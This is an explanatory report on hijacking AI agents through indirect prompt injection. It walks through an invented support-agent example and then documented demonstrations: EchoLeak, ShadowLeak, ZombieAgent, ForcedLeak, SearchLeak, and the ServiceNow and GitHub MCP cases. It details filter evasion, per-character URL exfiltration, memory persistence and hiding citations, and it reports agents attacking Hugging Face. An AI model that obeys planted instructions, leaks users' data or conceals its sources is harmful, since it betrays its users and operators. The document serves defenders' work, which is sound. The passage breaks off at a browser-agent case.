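# Hijacked AI agents and leaked data in production: documented attacks and what logs reveal

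## AI agent workflows, hijacking and data leakage

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a search, a database query or an email program. Companies connect agents to mail, documents, customer records and source code so they can do office work with little supervision, and this access makes them worth attacking. Hijacking an agent means making it follow an outsider's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. A hijacked agent can leak or change anything it has access to. Some attackers instead steal the credentials that connect the agent to the company's data, which can cause the same loss.

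### A support agent and its parts

An imaginary online bicycle shop uses an agent to answer its support email. Anyone can write to the support address. The agent reads each ticket, looks up the customer's record and emails a reply. It is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text but cannot open a database or send a message by itself. Ordinary software assembles the text the model receives at each step, called its context. The context starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions (answer questions about orders, be polite, offer no refund above fifty euros). It continues with the ticket, the earlier steps of the task and whatever the tools have returned.

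Suppose a customer, Ruth, asks where her bicycle is. The model writes a tool call, a request for the surrounding software to run a function. In this case, the function searches for the customer with Ruth's address. The software runs the search, adds her record to the context and passes the whole text to the model again. The model then writes a second tool call to email Ruth the delivery date.

The shop's agent reaches the ticket system and the customer database through connectors, standing links that let an AI product read or change data in another service. Many connectors now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data through small server programs. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as an open replacement for the separate integration developers had to build for each data source. The specification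 page, the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), describes a host application that coordinates the model and contains clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. In the shop, one server offers "read ticket" and "send email", and another offers "find customer". Each server receives only the information it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host.

That isolation keeps one server from reading another's traffic. It protects less against hijacking, because the host puts both servers' responses into the same context, where text from a ticket can influence the next request to the customer database. The database server then receives a well-formed request but has no access to the ticket that influenced it.

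The database also has to check who authorised a request. When the shop's administrator approves the connection, an authorisation server issues an OAuth token, a credential that lets one application act in another on a user's or company's behalf without a password. The agent's software presents the token at each lookup. The account behind the token is a non-human identity, meaning an account or credential that software uses. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that agents may keep working long after a person started the task, and this makes refresh tokens more important. Software uses them to obtain new access without asking anyone to approve it again, which is convenient for the operator but can also help a thief.

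Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a feature that lets an administrator authorise a connector once, after which employees inherit access through their existing groups. It also reports over 950 MCP servers in the connector directory of Claude, Anthropic's AI product, and more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP developer kits, a fourfold increase within the year. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since one automated build system can produce thousands, but the upward trend is hard to doubt.

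### Why text in a ticket can act as an instruction

A stranger sends the shop a ticket that begins with a plausible question about a late delivery, then tells the assistant, in the tone of a manager, to gather other customers' records and mail them out for an audit. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hijacks an agent by placing instructions in content it will read. In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes the indirect form as turning the application's user into the victim. One poisoned page or document can reach everyone whose application retrieves it. The attacker needs no access to the system prompt or the user's request. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) assumes only that the attacker controls part of what the tools fetch,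 such as an email, a shared document or a comment on a code repository.

SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in older software. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and a careless program passes them on to be run. Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so that it never executes the data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whatever its source. David C therefore argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an old class of flaw in which a program with high privileges makes a request on behalf of someone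 with low ones.

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" because the attack resembles SQL injection. David C considers the comparison dangerous because it leads security staff to expect the same kind of fix. The two largely agree on the substance, since Willison (2025) also writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that nobody knows a fully reliable way to prevent these attacks.

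Current models receive each passage inside tags that mark it as system prompt, user request or tool output, and they are trained to use tool output as information without following commands in it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether a model's internal representation of a passage follows its tag. The researchers wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in the different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. The researchers then tested the probe on text that read like a user's request but was tagged as tool output. Across four openly available models, the probe assigned this text to the user with an average probability of 76% to 88% and to the tool with at most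 20%, so the wording affected the result more than the tag did.

An agent was also more likely to obey a hidden command when the same measure was higher. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise web pages in which they had hidden a command to upload a secret file. They kept the command the same but varied the framing around it, for instance by claiming that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack worked 2% of the time where the probe's "user" score was lowest and 70% where it was highest. This explains why an attacker would write like someone with authority over the agent. The probed models were mid-sized, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the finding about their internals may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

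The shop could screen its tickets for instructions, but only to a degree. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a model cannot spot hostile text by asking whether the text affected its behaviour, because legitimate evidence affects behaviour too. Ruth's ticket has to change what the agent does or the agent is useless, and "please send the invoice to my new address" is an instruction that arrives as data. Lists of forbidden phrases fail because attackers can reword without limit. Willison regards a filter that catches 95% of attacks as a failure by the standards of web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one of twenty differently worded tickets would get through about 64% of the time.

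A ticket that passes the filter doesn't necessarily hijack the agent, because the model may ignore the planted paragraph and answer the question about the delivery. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. Reports of "injections found" therefore count different events from reports of "agents hijacked".

### The three conditions for theft

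Willison gives three conditions for a successful injection to become a theft: the agent must have access to private data, take in untrusted content, and be able to communicate with the outside. The bicycle shop's agent meets all three in ordinary use, because the customer records are private, strangers write the tickets, and the email function can send messages outside the company.

The theft would begin when the software fetches the stranger's ticket and places it in the model's context. Following the planted paragraph, the model writes a tool call for customer records. The database returns them because the token is valid and permits lookups. Once the records are in the context, the model writes a second call, and the mail service emails them out. The theft requires no leaked password or malfunctioning program. The email is the exfiltration channel, the route by which data leaves.

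Allowing the agent to email only the person who opened the ticket would not close that channel, since the attacker opened the ticket. A better restriction follows from a rule that David C takes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent handling the stranger's ticket could then look up only the stranger's own orders, if the ticket system verifies who is writing. The model might still follow the planted paragraph, but the database would reject any request for other customers' orders.

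Data can also leak through channels less visible than email. An attacker can use any web request whose address can contain data, including the request a chat window makes to load an image. Researchers at Aim Labs used an image request to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot in the EchoLeak demonstration, which *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) summarises. Vendors usually respond to such reports by closing the channel. This helps when one vendor controls every part of the product, but it helps much less when customers combine connectors themselves, as MCP encourages, because one connector may supply the private data, another the hostile text and a third the channel that carries the data out.

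The three conditions apply only to data theft. An attacker can also do damage without getting any data out, and this only requires an agent that reads untrusted content and has a tool that can do harm, such as deleting records or issuing refunds.

### Three routes to harm

Besides hijacking a model through the content it reads, an attacker can alter the software around it. The shop might install an MCP server for its database from a public repository, unaware that someone had changed the code to copy every result to an outside address. The model would work as the operator intended, and the data would still leak. Altered software can also carry instructions for an agent. Red Canary's *Threats to AI infrastructure* describes a real attack in which someone tampered with a programming extension for Amazon's Q assistant so that it would tell the agent to wipe the user's machine. The attempt failed,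 apparently because the attacker left a word out of the command. Because the prompt came in through the software, a filter on incoming documents would have missed it.

An attacker with stolen credentials doesn't need to hijack an agent. With a copy of the shop's OAuth token, they may be able to query the customer database directly, without using a ticket, a prompt or the model. In the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach, for example, thieves used tokens from a chat product to take data from its customers' systems.

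The routes need different fixes: tighter limits on what an agent may do while it reads text from strangers, checks on the software a company installs, and narrow, short-lived credentials. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, makes similar distinctions in its list of agent risks, which has separate entries for goal hijacking, supply-chain vulnerabilities, and the abuse of identities and privileges, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. Agents have also broken into systems without an outsider directing them, as roughly 700 OpenAI agents did at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

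### One lookup in two logs

After an incident, investigators depend on what the systems wrote down. An application log is a service's record of what happened in it: prompts, tool calls, queries, exports. An identity log records who or what signed in, with which credential, from where and with which permissions. When the agent looks up Ruth, the shop's customer database might write this line (both lines here are invented):

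`2026-09-14 10:42:07 customer-db actor=support-agent action=read record=48213 fields=name,email,address,orders`

The identity system might write this one for the same lookup:

`2026-09-14 10:42:07 identity=support-agent credential=oauth-7f3a result=accepted ip=203.0.113.24 scope=customers.read`

Only the first line, from the database log, shows whose record the agent read, and only the second, from the identity log, shows the credential and network address. If a thief used a copied token from elsewhere, the address in the identity log could reveal the theft. If a stranger's ticket hijacked the agent, the identity line would look normal, because the agent would be using its own token from its usual address. The database log would show an unusual run of record numbers, but neither log line would contain the ticket that caused it.

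For the ticket, an investigator needs another application log, the agent host's record of prompts and tool calls, if the shop has switched it on and kept it. David C advises operators to consider logging the model's full input and output along with its tool use, and to watch for failed calls, because attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works. Red Canary recommends examining sequences of tool calls over single ones. For example, a support agent routinely looks up a customer, but forty lookups in a minute followed by an email would be unusual.

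### What each kind of evidence can show

A demonstration is an attack that researchers carried out on a real product and reported to its maker. It proves that the attack worked on that product at that time. Willison lists more than a dozen AI products in which he had seen data-stealing injections reported between April 2023 and June 2025, and says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them. His list shows how common the flaw is among AI products, but not whether any criminal exploited it.

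Breaches prove harm because someone lost data or money. They are a poor basis for estimating how often attacks happen, since the public hears only about those that someone noticed and disclosed. Estimating frequency requires a scan or a survey, which might count planted instructions on web pages or exposed credentials in code. A scan of web pages finds injections that are present but doesn't show whether they succeeded.

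Experiments usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The rate applies to a particular attack on a particular model, so a low rate doesn't show that an agent is safe from other attacks. In a test of 100 attacks, Ye and colleagues found that a hidden command to upload a secret file succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one, where it reached 26%. When they added forged text in the style of the model's own reasoning, the rate rose to between 56% and 70%.

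Brodt and colleagues analyse 36 studies and incidents that affected AI products in real use, and find that many involved four or more stages of an attack (at least 21 according to the paper's abstract, at least 15 according to its introduction). The collection supports the claim that attacks have grown more elaborate. It can't be used to estimate how likely a particular business is to be attacked, because it mixes researchers' work with real incidents and includes cases chosen for their prominence.

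## Demonstrations on live products: assistants that leak what they can read

The bicycle shop's agent could email strangers, which gave a thief an obvious way to get records out. When researchers attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2025, it could not send email by itself. It could only write answers on an employee's screen, but an answer can contain a web address with private data in it. If the browser requests that address, the server's owner can read the full address in a log. For example, a request for `attacker.example/?name=ruth` reveals the name even if the page doesn't exist.

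Researchers have used this channel against several assistants. The five main cases here, from 2025 and 2026, are all demonstrations, and nobody has shown that a criminal used any of these attacks.

### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's material. When someone asks about the leave policy, for example, it searches their mailbox, files and Teams chats, puts the most relevant passages into the model's context and has the model write an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Only employees can query Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot searches those emails too. Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, only needed to be able to send an employee an email for its demonstration.

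The email first had to pass a classifier that Microsoft used to detect injections. Aim Labs worded the instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot, and the classifier let them through. Much office email consists of instructions to a colleague, so a stricter classifier would probably have blocked a lot of ordinary mail too. Aim Labs also blames a shortage of good examples of real injections to train such classifiers on.

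An attacker's email has no effect until Copilot retrieves it. Retrieval systems commonly convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects have similar embeddings. They convert the user's question the same way and fetch the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. A short email has one embedding, so it would come up only for a narrow range of questions. Aim Labs therefore wrote a very long email, expecting Copilot to split it into chunks and embed each one separately. The email had sections on topics such as onboarding, HR questions and leave of absence, each containing the same attack instructions. The researchers did not know how Copilot's retrieval worked internally. They report that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but they do not say how often.

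The retrieved text was now in the model's context alongside the employee's own files and messages. It contained instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in that context and build a web address from it. No defence stopped this step, which Aim Labs calls an "LLM scope violation". It is a case of the confused deputy that David C described.

The address then had to reach the employee's screen. Copilot's software removed links to outside sites from the model's answers, but it caught only one way of writing them in Markdown, the text-formatting conventions the answers use. It removed addresses that directly followed the link's text and missed those on a separate line further down, connected to the text by a label. At this stage the attack worked if the employee clicked the link. Some chat programs would have made the click unnecessary. PromptArmor, another security firm, points out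 that Telegram and Slack fetch a link to build a preview, which sends the same request as a click.

To avoid needing a click in Copilot, the researchers had the model include an image in its response. A browser loads images as soon as it displays the page, and the filter also missed images whose address was on a separate line. But the browser blocked the request because the attacker's server was not in the page's content security policy, Microsoft's list of domains the browser may load material from.

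The content security policy allowed several of Microsoft's own services, so Aim Labs searched them for one that would fetch an outside page on request. A SharePoint function did this only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but a Teams function needed no invitation. The browser asked Teams for the image, which the policy allowed, and Teams then requested the attacker's URL, which contained the stolen data. The policy could not block that second request because a content security policy restricts only requests from the browser.

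Copilot normally cites the documents it used for an answer, and a citation might have led the employee to the strange email. The email therefore included an instruction never to refer to it, giving compliance as the reason, and Copilot did not cite the email.

According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and the public advisory followed on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Customers did not have to install anything, and Aim Labs knows of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack before the fix. Microsoft told the researchers that no customers were affected.

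Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that the product was in commercial use, not that anyone stole data. The attack was also "zero-click": the victim didn't have to click anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email. Willison saw less novelty in it and called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. An earlier case supports his view. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger recalls reporting a zero-click leak of this type to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft responded that May by giving Bing Chat a content security policy. EchoLeak added a way past several defences in a row, including a content security policy.

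### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent: a contest over one channel in ChatGPT

EchoLeak depended on the employee's browser to load the image. The security company Radware found a way to send the request from OpenAI's own servers. Radware's attack targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to thirty minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Deep Research can open web pages, and users can connect it to Gmail.

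Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an email that looked like a note about a company restructuring but contained instructions for an AI agent. An attacker could hide these with tiny type or white text on a white background. The instructions told the agent to find an employee's name and home address elsewhere in the inbox and look them up in an online staff directory, which was really the attacker's server.

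Unusually, the report also describes the failed attempts. The agent refused a plain instruction to send personal data to an outside address, and refused again when the email claimed that a user had requested the transfer. It also ran a web search for the suspicious address instead of opening it. The researchers then asked the agent about its tools, learned that one of them opened web pages directly, and named that tool in the email. ChatGPT was displaying part of its reasoning at the time, which helped them see where each attempt failed. Telling the agent to keep retrying because of a supposed bad connection got more requests through, though some arrived without the data.

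In the version that worked, the model first encoded the name and address in Base64, a way of rewriting data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The email presented this as a security measure, but anyone can reverse Base64 without a key. According to Radware, the encoding worked because the layer carrying out the request received only a harmless-looking string. The finished email succeeded in 100% of repeated tests, but only after people had tuned it against this one product. Testing that stopped after the first two emails would have missed the vulnerability in Deep Research.

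Because the request came from OpenAI's cloud, it never crossed the victim's network or browser, where a company's monitoring might have caught it. OpenAI had introduced a feature called url_safe in December 2023 to check the addresses of images in the chat window, but Radware found no restriction on where the agent's browsing tool could send requests. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September.

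OpenAI also restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it had received them. The model would refuse to add anything to the end of an address, even when explicitly told to. This appears to stop it from leaking a name by putting it in the address it requests.

But the choice between several addresses also carries information. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack in which an email contained a ready-made web address for each letter and digit, and one for a space. ChatGPT leaked a name by opening the matching addresses in order. Every request complied with OpenAI's rule, and the attacker could read the name from the server log.

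Rehberger noted on Embrace The Red in 2023 that with this method, requests can arrive out of order, and a browser may answer a repeated request from a stored copy, so that it never reaches the server. Radware dealt with the ordering by giving each position in the text its own set of addresses. To leak "Anna", the model opens the addresses for A in first position, N in second, N in third and A in fourth. All four are different, and the attacker can sort them afterwards. A block of *b* characters needs 26*b* addresses for letters and 10*b* for digits, so ten characters take 360. The method is slow compared with ShadowLeak, but a six-digit login code needs only 60 addresses and six requests.

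ZombieAgent could also persist beyond the conversation in which it began by using Memory, a ChatGPT feature that stores notes about the user and consults them in later chats. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using Memory in a chat after it had used a connector, and from opening an attacker's address stored in Memory. Radware got around both restrictions. The victim had to share a file with ChatGPT only once, and instructions in the file made ChatGPT save two rules to Memory. One rule was to respond to every new message by first reading an email from the attacker with a particular subject line and carrying out its instructions. The other was to save any sensitive information the user shared. ChatGPT could still read Memory before opening the mailbox, and the restriction on stored addresses did not apply because the addresses were in the email.

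In another variant, ChatGPT leaked email addresses from the inbox, and the attacker's server sent the same malicious email to each address. The researchers also changed a user's stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice, an attack that did not require a way to send data out.

Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025. Bugcrowd, which handled the report for OpenAI, reproduced the attack four days later, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December. Radware's report describes only the company's own demonstrations. It does not support the claim that data thefts had already occurred, which appears in an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026).

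OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026) sets out a stricter rule. ChatGPT may fetch an address automatically only if a crawler has already recorded that exact address on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations. OpenAI reasons that an address that was public independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If the address isn't on record, the agent must try another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI also applies the check to searches and page visits in Deep Research. Radware's set of addresses would fail this check unless the crawler had already found them.

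An attacker could use pages that are already in the index. On Embrace The Red, Rehberger points out that anyone with a reasonably large website probably has 36 indexed pages, enough to assign one to each letter and digit. With thousands of pages, an attacker could also assign one to each common word. Rehberger considers the rule a significant improvement, but suggests also preventing the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. OpenAI claims protection only against quiet leaks through the address, and does not promise that the pages ChatGPT reads are free of hostile instructions.

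Anthropic's Claude had a similar rule with a similar gap. It could open addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, but also links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site that told Claude to find the user's profile by following links letter by letter, and so learned the user's name, home city and employer. Willison (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had since stopped Claude from following links inside pages it has fetched.

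### ForcedLeak: a trusted domain that had expired

OpenAI says it did not rely on a list of trusted sites, partly because a trusted site may redirect visitors elsewhere. Salesforce did rely on such a list, which failed for a more basic reason than redirects.

Salesforce sells software for managing customer records, and Agentforce is its platform for AI agents. Many of its customers have a web form for people interested in their products. Each submission becomes a record called a lead. According to the data security company Varonis, the form's description field accepts up to 42,000 characters, which is plenty of room for a prompt injection. The security firm Noma put one in that field. When an employee asked Agentforce to process the lead, the agent read the description and followed the injected instructions.

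The agent's instructions came from an outsider and resembled a list of routine questions. In the version Willison reproduces, they told the agent to count the leads, answer a trivial question about mixing colours, list the leads' email addresses, and finish with an image whose address contained that list. Salesforce's content security policy should have blocked the image, but it still allowed a domain that Salesforce had let expire. The researchers registered that domain and received the data on their server. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, quotes Noma's view that without this bypass the exfiltration "would have been impossible".

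Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Its severity score was 9.4, slightly above EchoLeak's, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* notes. Salesforce took back the domain. From 8 September it also enforced a list of trusted addresses, which prevents Agentforce from sending output to any others, according to The Hacker News (2025). This added a check when the agent produces a link, whereas Salesforce had previously relied on the browser to refuse the image.

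The new list still needs careful upkeep, which involves more than checking who currently owns each domain. Two demonstrations that Willison collected in January 2026 used domains that belonged to the expected companies. Superhuman's email assistant could load images from `docs.google.com`, which also hosts Google Forms. A form stores data that arrives in a web address, so the attacker only had to create one and read the entries. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could connect to Anthropic's own API, and an attacker who supplied their own API key could make it upload the user's files to the attacker's account. Defenders reviewing such a list should therefore check whether outsiders can store data on each domain and whether they can use it to fetch other addresses.

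### SearchLeak: an injection combined with ordinary web flaws

SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) is a separate flaw that Varonis found in Microsoft 365 Copilot's Enterprise Search and published on 15 June 2026. Like EchoLeak, it sent data out through a Microsoft service, but it began with a link that the victim had to click rather than an email that Copilot retrieved.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that used a link to Microsoft's real website, which a reputation filter was unlikely to block. The address of a Copilot search page can include the search text, so the link opened the page with the attacker's query already filled in. Copilot treated this text as instructions and followed them as soon as the page loaded. The attacker used them to make Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put an email's subject line into an image address. Subject lines can be valuable because many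 services put login codes in them. With the victim's permissions, Copilot could also reach calendar entries and files in SharePoint and OneDrive.

Microsoft had a defence against images in answers: its software wrapped the answer in a code block, which makes a browser display markup as plain text. But the software did this only when the answer was complete, and Copilot shows its answers as the model writes them. The browser therefore requested the image before the answer was wrapped. This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first.

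The content security policy still kept the browser from contacting the attacker's server directly, but it allowed requests to Bing, whose search-by-image feature fetches a picture from any address it is given. The browser sent Bing an address on the attacker's server with the email title in it, and Bing requested that address. This is server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to make a request on their behalf. EchoLeak used Teams in the same way. The policy that Aim Labs published in June 2025 already listed Bing's domains. After closing the Teams route, Microsoft evidently either did not check every permitted service for the same behaviour or checked and missed this one.

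Both web flaws are of types that security teams have known for years. Varonis argues that they were harmless here without the injection, since an attacker would have had no other way to get markup into Copilot's answer. The injection also depended on the flaws, because it would have found the data but had no way to send it if Microsoft had cleaned the answer before displaying it or Bing had refused to fetch the address. Conventional security work can fix both flaws fully, but no one can promise the same for the injection.

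Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale, but its CVSS score was a medium 6.5 because the attack requires the user to click. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) also lists a score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, but The Next Web found 6.5 in the database's entry. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and has no evidence of malicious use.

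Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a later attack on the consumer version of Copilot. A link again made Copilot run the attacker's text, and Copilot then sent out data from connected apps such as Gmail by opening a web address that contained the data. ShadowLeak used essentially the same channel in ChatGPT, which OpenAI had closed four months before Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025. Microsoft completed the patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis knows of no attacks that exploited the flaw.

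### What a collection of successes can show

The makers changed their products in response to these demonstrations, and Bugcrowd reproduced ZombieAgent independently. It is much harder to say how often such attacks would work, because the researchers chose the products and published what succeeded, and there is no count of the assistants that withstood the attacks. Aim Labs, Radware and Varonis also promote their protective products alongside their findings, which doesn't make the findings false but gives the companies a reason to stress the danger.

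Although no exploitation is known, attackers may have used these flaws undetected. They could have used EchoLeak for the roughly four months between report and fix, ForcedLeak for 42 days and ZombieAgent for 81, plus however long each flaw existed before anyone reported it. The attacks left victims little to notice, and OpenAI was best placed to detect leaks from its own servers. It is still quite possible that no criminal tried these attacks, since EchoLeak took specialists some tedious searching through Microsoft's services, while a thief with a stolen token can query a database directly.

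OpenAI and Salesforce responded mainly by restricting where data could go. After EchoLeak, Microsoft also began stripping separate-line links and embedded images from incoming external content, Reddy and Gujral report. None of these changes stops a model from following hostile text that reaches it. Restricting where data can go is still worthwhile, and Willison considers the route out generally the easiest of his three conditions to remove. But ZombieAgent came less than two months after the fix for ShadowLeak, and SearchLeak about a year after the fix for EchoLeak, so a company that connects an assistant to its mail should expect more ways to extract data to be found.

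In the table, "none" under clicks means that the victim only had to use the assistant in the ordinary way.

| Demonstration and product | Entry point | Data reached | Way out | Clicks needed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email from outside | Anything in Copilot's context, including mail, files and chats | Image address, through Teams | None | On Microsoft's servers, May 2025 |
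| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research | Email with hidden instructions | Gmail inbox | Address with data added, opened from OpenAI's servers | None | Early August 2025; ChatGPT may no longer alter addresses |
| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT | Email; a shared file for the lasting version | Connected apps, chats and Memory | Fixed addresses, one per character | None for the email; the user must share the file once | 16 December 2025; OpenAI described its public-address rule in January 2026 |
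| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce | Public web form | Customer records, such as leads' email addresses | Image address on an expired trusted domain | None | Domain recovered; trusted addresses enforced from 8 September 2025 |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Link to Microsoft's own site | Mail, calendar and indexed files | Image address, through Bing | One | On Microsoft's servers, by June 2026 |

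## Demonstrations on live products: agents that act on an outsider's orders

Copilot and ChatGPT mostly leaked data by writing or opening a web address. Since 2025, researchers have also made agents with more tools edit records, give someone administrator rights, send mail in an employee's name and pass part of a job to another agent. None of the cases below is known to have involved an actual theft, and the main attack on agent memory took place in a test environment, not on a live product.

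### ServiceNow: one ticket and two agents

Companies use ServiceNow's software to keep support tickets and other internal records. Its AI agents, called Now Assist, each have a narrow job, such as categorising tickets or editing records, and can get help from other agents when they cannot finish a task alone. In 2025, Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, found that an attacker could exploit this cooperation through a ticket.

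Two background programs arrange the help. One hands out tasks, and the other, called the Orchestrator, looks for the agent best suited to each. The Orchestrator can only pick agents that belong to the same team and have a "discoverable" setting switched on. Agents published to the same chat channel meet both conditions by default. According to Costello, even most administrators don't know that the two programs exist.

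For his test, Costello published two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and categorised tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. He then logged in as a user who could create tickets but not read other people's, and created one. Its description told any agent reading it to copy the text of a second, confidential ticket into the new ticket before doing anything else, and to find other agents if it needed help. When the administrator set the first agent to work on the new ticket, the agents carried out the instruction, even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on. The low-privileged user could then read the confidential text in their own ticket.

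Both agents had the same permissions. Unless a customer configures them differently, Now Assist agents run with the permissions of the user who started the conversation, in this case the administrator. The second agent had a tool for changing records that the first lacked. ServiceNow's access check on the confidential ticket worked correctly, since the administrator was allowed to read it. David C recommends that an agent's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, and under that rule the check would have denied access. Running agents with a user's permissions also makes it harder to tell afterwards who was behind a change.

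In other tests, Costello got agents to give an attacker's account the administrator role and, on a system that could send email, to mail out the contents of records.

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. ServiceNow also emailed customers about the risk but left the feature on by default, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. Costello, too, said that the problem "isn't a bug in the AI" (The Hacker News, 2025). He blames the default settings and thinks communication between agents should stay off until a customer turns it on. AdExchanger contrasts this with ServiceNow's quick fix for BodySnatcher, another flaw his team found, which let an outsider who knew an account holder's email address impersonate them.

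Costello seems right that the feature should be opt-in, because customers can't make a sensible decision about a feature they don't know they have. But that change wouldn't protect a company that wants its agents to cooperate. ServiceNow also has a reasonable case for its position. Specialised agents are useful largely because they can hand work to each other, and customers can change every setting Costello objects to. He also concedes that the only real fix is to have a person check the agents' work, which would undercut the automation customers are paying for.

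For those companies, AppOmni recommends "supervised" mode for any tool that changes records or sends email, so that a person reviews each action first. It says the attack works only when tools run without such review. It also advises administrators to check a system property, off by default, that makes an agent run all its tools unsupervised if any one of them is set to run that way. Putting agents in separate teams would also help, because the agent that reads tickets could no longer call the one that edits records. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for these agents, but none of this advice requires buying it.

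### GitHub: a token that covered too much

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack that needs only one agent. In the demonstration, a user has connected Claude Desktop to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server. GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories, and anyone can file a bug report, called an issue, on a public one. The demonstration account had a public repository with a Pacman game and several private repositories containing personal information.

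The attacker filed an issue on the Pacman project with instructions to publish information about its author. The user then made a routine request for Claude to look at the open issues. Claude read the hostile issue, opened the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to the project's files. Anyone could read the pull request because the Pacman repository was public. It revealed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and their salary. Willison notes in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that the GitHub MCP server alone met all three of his conditions for theft.

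heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach private data because GitHub's server worked on the user's own account. The user's credential allowed each request. Invariant Labs calls this a critical vulnerability in the server, but also writes, more accurately, that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching it.

If the token had been limited to the Pacman repository, Claude could have followed every instruction in the issue and still had no private data to publish. A commenter called losvedir makes this point in the forum thread *GitHub MCP exploited*, adding that GitHub already offers tokens limited to a single repository. The token's broad access therefore mattered more than any bug. It also mattered more than the choice of model, since a model that resists this issue may follow a better-worded one.

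Narrow tokens are less convenient because a developer with ten projects would have to create and swap them, which is presumably why many developers give an agent one token that covers everything. Invariant Labs proposes a rule, enforced by its own software, that limits an agent to one repository per session. An agent that had read the Pacman issues could not then open a private project in the same session. The rule would also block legitimate work across two repositories, such as updating a program together with the library it uses.

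By default, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each tool call. Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" instead, though it gives no figure. Even a user who reads every request would have to notice that checking one project's issues shouldn't involve opening another project.

### Browser agents: forged clicks and hostile invitations

A browser agent works in websites where the user has already signed in, so it doesn't need a connector to GitHub or Gmail. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, can read pages, click and type on those sites. In spring 2026, the security company LayerX found that the extension trusted any script running on claude.ai, including scripts that other extensions had placed there.

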